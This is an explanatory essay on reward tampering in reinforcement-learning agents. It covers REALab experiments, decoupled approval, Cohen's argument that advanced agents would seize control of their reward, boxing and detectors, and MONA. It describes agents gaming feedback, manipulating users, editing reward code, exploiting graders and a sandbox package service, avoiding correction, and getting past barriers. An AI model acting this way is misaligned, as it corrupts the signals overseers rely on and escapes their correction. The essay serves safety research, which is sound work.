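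Some tasks allow a measure that doesn't depend on the supervisor's opinions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who has been reading inaccurate news and may approve of an action that she would reject if she knew better. Her false beliefs don't change her bank balance, so a designer who rewarded the agent for the balance would avoid that corruption. But the balance leaves out everything she values besides money, which means the designer would be accepting more reward gaming in exchange for less tampering.

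### Putting a learned model in the person's place

A designer can replace the human supervisor with a reward model trained on the supervisor's past judgements. While the reward model's parameters stay fixed, no message can make it dependent on the agent or change its standards for later answers. In REALab's terms, the agent could still push the offset block but could no longer move the base. But a text that misleads the reward model once will mislead it every time, and the agent can try far more texts on a program than on a busy person.

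The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study were language models with fixed parameters, and the agent still learned what they would reward. The researchers also tried having a language model judge remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the agent learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence.

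A reward model also needs new human judgements as the agent starts producing work unlike anything in the old data. If those judgements come from people who have been using the agent, its influence on them passes into the next version of the reward model. People who have never used the agent would be less influenced by it, but they may know too little about the new work to rate it well.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also tested rewards that involved no human judgement. The question-answering model earned a reward only when its answer was correct, and the programming model only when its program passed every test. Correctness rose and the misleading behaviour decreased. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, because nothing in this reward encouraged the question-answering model to explain itself well, and evaluators often marked its answers as "unsure". Such a reward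 also requires someone to have the right answers or a complete set of tests beforehand. Nobody has these for a research proposal or personal advice, so a person still has to read what the agent wrote and decide whether to believe it.

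## Why isolation does not remove the reason to tamper

Barriers, tripwires and cross-register checks make tampering harder, but an agent that gets past them may still get better feedback by tampering than by doing its task. Uesato and colleagues point out that whether an agent tampers depends on both its ability and its incentives. A learning method creates an incentive to tamper if it reinforces tampering that raises the observed feedback. That incentive may have no effect on a weak agent but still lead a stronger one to tamper.

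### The argument from capability

The case against relying on isolation alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Feedback has to reach the learning algorithm through something physical.
2. A capable enough agent can influence that physical thing.
3. A method that maximises observed feedback reinforces such influence whenever it raises the feedback.
4. Isolation therefore has to improve as fast as the agent's capability.

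Few people dispute that feedback is physical, a point Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, discusses in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. When people give an agent a reward function, they set up an arrangement in the world, such as a button in an office or a program that processes a video feed, even though they talk about the function as if it were pure mathematics.

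It is less obvious that a capable agent can always influence that arrangement. Careful engineering might make feedback secure in practice, even if nobody can prove it secure against every conceivable agent. Watanabe (2026), in *The Off-Support Barrier*, argues that the most important limits should be enforced by the system around the agent, for example by making the answers to a test unreadable and blocking all outgoing network traffic. If training only penalizes tampering, an agent can still benefit from it when the gain exceeds the penalty. An enforced limit offers no such trade-off and does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

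Watanabe adds that the software enforcing a sandbox also has bugs. One proposed remedy is to give an agent everything it needs before it starts, which would have removed the need for the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in 2026. Watanabe makes a theoretical argument and doesn't test whether such measures would work.

Cohen thinks people could quite likely box even a very advanced agent together with its operator, if they severely restricted the operator's movements and added many tripwires. But he expects few developers to go to this effort unless regulation requires it.

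Even a very good barrier has to withstand many attempts. If it fails in one episode in a million and training lasts ten million episodes, the agent should get through about ten times, and each success can make the next more likely. If a more capable agent gets through ten times as often, the barrier has to become ten times better to keep the expected number of failures at ten.

The case for strengthening the box as agents become more capable is most convincing for agents whose ordinary work teaches them the skills they would need to tamper, such as programming or persuading people. An agent that improves at chess has not necessarily become better at escaping from a container, so it may not need a better box. Developers can also use capable models to look for weaknesses, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do.

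### Whether a trained agent would pursue reward

Some alignment researchers reject the idea that reinforcement learning naturally produces agents that pursue reward. In their view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a robot earns a reward for watering plants. Training strengthens its habits of finding dry soil and tipping the watering can, and the robot may never think about the reward. If it later learns that pressing a button would also produce a reward, it may have no reason to care. It might even avoid the button, because a reward for pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, and then the plants might go dry.

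People are often used as an example in this debate because the human brain learns partly from reward signals, yet most people don't devote their lives to stimulating those signals. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they didn't learn from reward, so he considers people a poor guide to an agent trained by reinforcement alone. This reply is not decisive, because an innate drive could itself work by making certain experiences rewarding.

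Cohen has a better reply, based on tasks that require an agent to find out what earns reward. Imagine an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to test ideas about where the points come from. Cohen argues that an agent that is good at this must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and that it would discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. A critic can accept the first claim but doubt the second, because an agent might use the score to learn what a game requires without having any interest in rewriting the score.

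Language models make it harder to dismiss the possibility that an agent will seek reward for its own sake. They are trained on text about rewards and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this later training can strengthen. Their record of cheating doesn't settle whether they seek reward, because most of it consists of finding unintended ways to pass a task, which a model could do without caring about the reward signal. Even in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, which made tampering easy, the model edited its reward code in only about one trial in 700.

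The objection is also weaker against the claim that training reinforces tampering than against the claim that agents will plan it. The agents in REALab did not need a concept of reward to learn to move blocks. If an agent's early habits shape its later goals, a barrier may be most useful at the start of training, before the agent has learned to care about anything else.

### Two explanations for the same reward

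Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would not have to discover tampering by accident. They analyse an idealised agent that must learn its goal from observation. If its designers send a high reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

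Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is further from the agent.
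- The reward equals the number the camera sees. He calls this the proximal model.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the distal and proximal models predict every reward equally well. The agent can tell them apart by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the distal model. From then on, it can get more reward by controlling what the camera sees than by improving the world.

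BoMAI's memory-cell problem has the same structure, and its designers tried to solve it with a penalty on memory. Cohen and colleagues instead ask what an agent would do without such a precaution. Their argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen's essay sets out along with reasons each might fail:

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does | The agent may do its task without asking where its reward comes from |
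| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts accordingly | The designers may make it pessimistic about the unknown, or keep its behaviour close to a person's |
| It does not begin with a large bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only seen chessboards may find "winning earns reward" far simpler than a theory about computers |
| It can test the two models cheaply | A myopic agent has little time to benefit, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot use the result |
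| It can probably achieve anything that people cannot rule out in theory, given enough possible actions | A sealed room may provide a theoretical reason why it cannot affect its reward from outside |
| It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win | The agent may not be advanced enough |

The third and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is right, and testing the models costs ten steps without any reward. An agent that considers both models equally likely and plans *H* steps ahead expects

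- 0.5 × *H* from honest work, and
- 0.75 × (*H* − 10) from running the test and then doing whatever earns more.

The test is worth running if *H* is more than 30. If the agent assigns the proximal model a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the second figure becomes 0.5005 × (*H* − 10), and the test is worth running only if the agent plans more than about 10,000 steps ahead. A bias against the proximal model can therefore protect an agent with a short horizon but fail for one with a very long horizon.

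One of the interviewers asked whether designers could show the agent some false readings in training and tell it not to count them. Cohen replied that they would also have to send that instruction through a physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly different proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He thought adding such complications might eventually make the proximal model too complex for the agent to take seriously, and said he would like people to investigate this.

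The first four assumptions lead only to an agent that tests where its reward comes from and then prefers to tamper. The more drastic conclusion, that it would try to take control from people, also requires the last two, so someone can doubt it and still accept the argument about tampering. Cohen argues that an agent that merely changed the number in its own memory would risk being shut down, so it would have to secure its reward against any human interference. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, he and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

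Cohen estimates that if developers make no effort to avoid meeting these assumptions, there is a 10% chance that at least one would fail for every dangerously advanced agent they run. He calls this figure optimistic, but it is his personal estimate and does not come from any experiment.

### Decoupled approval

A designer can try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by tampering, instead of building a stronger box. Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, in which the agent receives a rating for an action chosen independently of the one it takes.

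The supervisor's feedback is approval, a rating of how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent can therefore be myopic and choose the action with the highest expected rating. If it were rated only on actions it had taken, it could still tamper by taking an action that raised its own rating.

The supervisor could prevent this by rating each proposed action before the agent takes it. Even if the agent then tampered, the rating for that action would already have arrived unaltered. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval is meant to have a similar effect without the wait:

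1. In state *S*, the agent draws an action *A* from its policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses actions.
2. It independently draws a second action, *K*, from the same policy.
3. It takes *A*, which produces the new state *S′*, and asks the supervisor to rate *K*.
4. It uses the observed rating to change how likely it is to choose *K*.

The agent can still tamper through the action it takes, *A*, but the altered rating is for *K*, the action being rated. Because *A* and *K* are independent, tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally on average.

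#### Why the bonus cancels out

Uesato and colleagues prove this for corruption that adds the same amount to every rating given in a particular state. If *b*(*S′*) is the amount added, the observed rating is

δ(*S*, *K*) + *b*(*S′*).

The action *A* influences *S′*, but *K* does not. The expected rating for any *K* is therefore its true rating plus the same average bonus, so the differences between actions stay correct.

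In the version of the method based on policy gradients, the agent adjusts its policy directly. If π(*K*) is the probability of choosing *K*, each update is proportional to

(observed rating) × ∇ log π(*K*),

where ∇ log π(*K*) is the direction in which to change the agent's parameters to make *K* more likely. On average, the bonus contributes

E[*b*] × Σ π(*K*) ∇ log π(*K*) = E[*b*] × ∇ Σ π(*K*) = E[*b*] × ∇1 = 0.

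E[*b*] is the average bonus, and the sums run over all the actions the agent could ask about. The probabilities of these actions always add up to 1, so the bonus cannot make every action more likely. On average, the agent changes its policy just as it would have with uncorrupted approval.

Suppose that an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. In ordinary learning, the agent gets a rating for what it did, so work earns 1 and tampering earns 0 + 10 = 10. With decoupled approval, and with the agent taking each action half the time, the ratings are:

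| Action rated | If the agent worked | If the agent tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Work is now ahead by 1, the true difference. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, and work would still be ahead by 1. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering or even know it is possible.

The bonus does slow learning. A single rating for work may be 1 or 11, depending on what the agent happened to do, so the agent needs many ratings to detect a difference of 1. With these numbers, it would need roughly 200 ratings of each action before the difference was twice its standard error.

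#### When tampering favours itself

The method can fail if tampering raises some ratings more than others. Uesato and colleagues are concerned about "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the ratings that those same actions receive. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded by an assistant is good for her. She would then rate persuasion higher but ordinary help the same as before.

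Suppose that tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating tampering:

| Action rated | If the agent worked | If the agent tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The learner now receives ratings of 1 for work and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper more. Drawing the two actions independently does not help enough, because the agent tampers often enough to inflate the ratings of tampering.

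The result depends on how often the agent tampers. If it tampers a fraction *p* of the time, tampering has an average rating of 10*p*, which beats the rating of 1 for work only if *p* is greater than 0.1. If the agent starts out tampering in 5% of cases, tampering has an average rating of 0.5, and the agent would learn to do it less. But if the bonus were 1,000 instead of 10, tampering once in 500 steps would be enough to reinforce it.

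Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can still work when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but leave a rigorous treatment to future work. No method works if tampering replaces every rating with the same number, because the ratings then contain no information about which action is better.

#### Results in REALab

The researchers tested decoupled approval on the Unlock Door task, where the agents could reach the registers. They compared it with ordinary approval, in which agents were also myopic but were rated on the actions they took. They also tested a version based on Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for each action instead of adjusting the policy directly.

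| Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning, ordinary approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |

The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure feedback, and its true return was slightly lower, 13.7 compared with 14.8. The Q-learning version did better than ordinary approval but worse than the policy-gradient version.

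Q-learning needs a correction because an agent asks about some actions more often than others and so updates their estimated values more often. The correction makes smaller changes to values the agent updates frequently. Uesato and colleagues show that Q-learning can settle on tampering without the correction, even when all ratings receive the same bonus. They prove that with the correction, the differences between the estimated values eventually match the differences in true approval. The proof applies to an agent that stores a separate value for every state and action. They suggest that using a neural network instead may have made the correction less effective in REALab.

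Each result is an average over two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between runs, so the fall from 18% to 6% is unlikely to be chance. The small rise in return for the policy-gradient agent could be chance, since returns varied by up to about 1. It is encouraging that the method worked even though REALab does not fully satisfy the assumption behind the proof.

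The main limitation is that the supervisor was a neural network already trained on the task with true rewards. It could rate any action almost perfectly, with no loss of accuracy from fatigue over the agents' about 100 million training steps. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent did not take, without seeing what they would have led to. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this can make approval harder to give, and suggest that AI systems might help the supervisor judge.

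Cohen has a more basic objection to using people's estimates of an action's long-term value, which is that nobody understands the world well enough to give correct estimates for an advanced agent's most creative plans. He argues that an agent trained on these estimates would learn to choose whatever a person considered most promising, and so would do little better than an agent trained to imitate a thoughtful person. If he is right, approval can make an agent safer but limits it to plans its supervisor can recognise as good.

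### Other ways to remove the gain

In current-reward-function optimisation, an agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now, even if a plan would change that function. If Θ*ₜ* stands for the reward function in use at step *t*, an ordinary agent at step *k* maximises the sum of

*R*(*Sₜ*; Θ*ₜ*)

over future steps. The modified agent replaces Θ*ₜ* with Θ*ₖ*, its current reward function.

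In the rocks and diamonds world, an ordinary agent gains by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything. The modified agent judges that plan by its current values, which give one diamond and two rocks a reward of −1 instead of 3. It would do better to leave the rocks and deliver only the diamond. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argue in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a clear design principle like this means people don't have to guess which agents are safe.

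The method can also make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of the same world in which the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent walks past the user. If the agent anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and continues to collect rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function would guide all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

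Neither version prevents an agent from covering a camera. Everitt and colleagues propose another remedy for that, but Cohen objects that it requires designers to give the agent a correct model of its environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that maximises a hypothetical reward function, the one its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent gains nothing directly by manipulating its users, because this doesn't change the reward function they would have given it under the harmless policy. But it may ignore a genuine correction that they would not have made under that policy.

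MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, applies myopia to tasks with several steps. Training reinforces each step according to its immediate reward and an overseer's view of how useful the step will be later. It does not pass credit back from later rewards.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write weak tests, because the program will pass them more easily. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on the overseer's judgement of the tests, so the agent gains nothing from a plan that the overseer does not recognise as useful. However, the agent can still gain from a single action that immediately raises the reward for that action. The myopic agents in REALab that learned from ordinary approval had the same weakness.

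### What happens when the box is gone

An agent that behaves well in a box may do so only because it cannot do otherwise. Suppose two agents collect apples equally well, but one would ignore a register wherever it was, while the other would move it if it could. If a wall surrounds every register during training, both agents behave the same way and receive the same feedback, so training does not favour the honest one.

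Watanabe makes a general version of this argument. If two models behave the same in every situation the training data covers, repeating examples or giving some more weight cannot show which model is safe. The designer has to add new situations, such as a simulated register with no wall around it, and work out which ones matter.

Perfect isolation also leaves Cohen's two explanations of reward unresolved. The agent's reward could depend on the magic box itself or on what the camera sees. The agent cannot put anything between the two, so it never learns that the camera determines its reward. It finishes training with both explanations still possible, and may test them as soon as it can.

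The risk of tampering depends partly on whether the agent is still learning. If its designers have switched learning off, it cannot learn to tamper from accidentally colliding with a register, although it may already have habits that lead it to tamper. If it keeps learning from ordinary rewards, it has the same incentive to tamper as it would without the box. If it tampered accidentally at the 6% rate measured in REALab for an agent with secure feedback, it would have about a 95% chance of disturbing a register within 50 episodes. Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning, because such agents are more capable.

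Habits that language models learn in training can reappear in new settings. Anthropic's models, for example, learned to exploit some graders and then cheated with others. Training had rewarded those models for cheating, so their behavior is weaker evidence about a model that never had the opportunity to cheat.

Decoupled approval has an advantage here because its agents can train without a box. In REALab, they could reach the registers throughout training and still learned to concentrate on apples. Removing a wall would therefore not give them a new opportunity to tamper, at least in rooms like those. But Uesato and colleagues do not claim to know how such agents would behave elsewhere. Their proofs mostly treat each state separately, whereas a neural network generalizes from one situation to another, sometimes wrongly. The researchers consider it an open question whether an agent could still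 have an incentive to tamper after training with checks that had successfully prevented it.

### Combining detection with changed incentives

Decoupled approval does not teach an agent to avoid tampering as such. If the quickest route to an apple passes through a register, a supervisor who doesn't notice the register may approve of that route, and the agent will take it. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend adding a detector to discourage the tampering it detects, while decoupling keeps undetected tampering from being reinforced.

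Suppose that a detector checks each action submitted for rating, recognises tampering half the time and then subtracts 5 from the rating. This lowers the average rating for tampering by 2.5. In the earlier example, where tampering adds 10 to any rating and the agent takes each action half the time, the results are:

| Learning method | Work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no detector | 1 | 10 |
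| Ordinary, with detector | 1 | 7.5 |
| Decoupled, no detector | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled, with detector | 6 | 2.5 |

With ordinary learning, the detector is too weak to make work a better choice than tampering, and the agent can gain even more by learning to evade it. With decoupled approval, the same detector increases work's lead over tampering from 1 to 3.5, and the lead would still be 1 if the agent learned to evade the detector completely.

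This combination does not solve the problem of self-aggrandising actions, where tampering raises only its own ratings. The detector lowers tampering's average from 5 to 2.5, which is still more than the 1 for work. The penalty would have to exceed 8 for work to have the higher average. A barrier can help by making successful tampering rarer. If it blocked nine out of ten attempts, tampering would affect 5% of ratings instead of 50%, and its average would fall to 0.5 even without a detector. Training would then favour work, and the agent would try to tamper less often. With ordinary learning, the same barrier would only produce a tie at 1, and an agent that became slightly better at getting past it would again average more by tampering.
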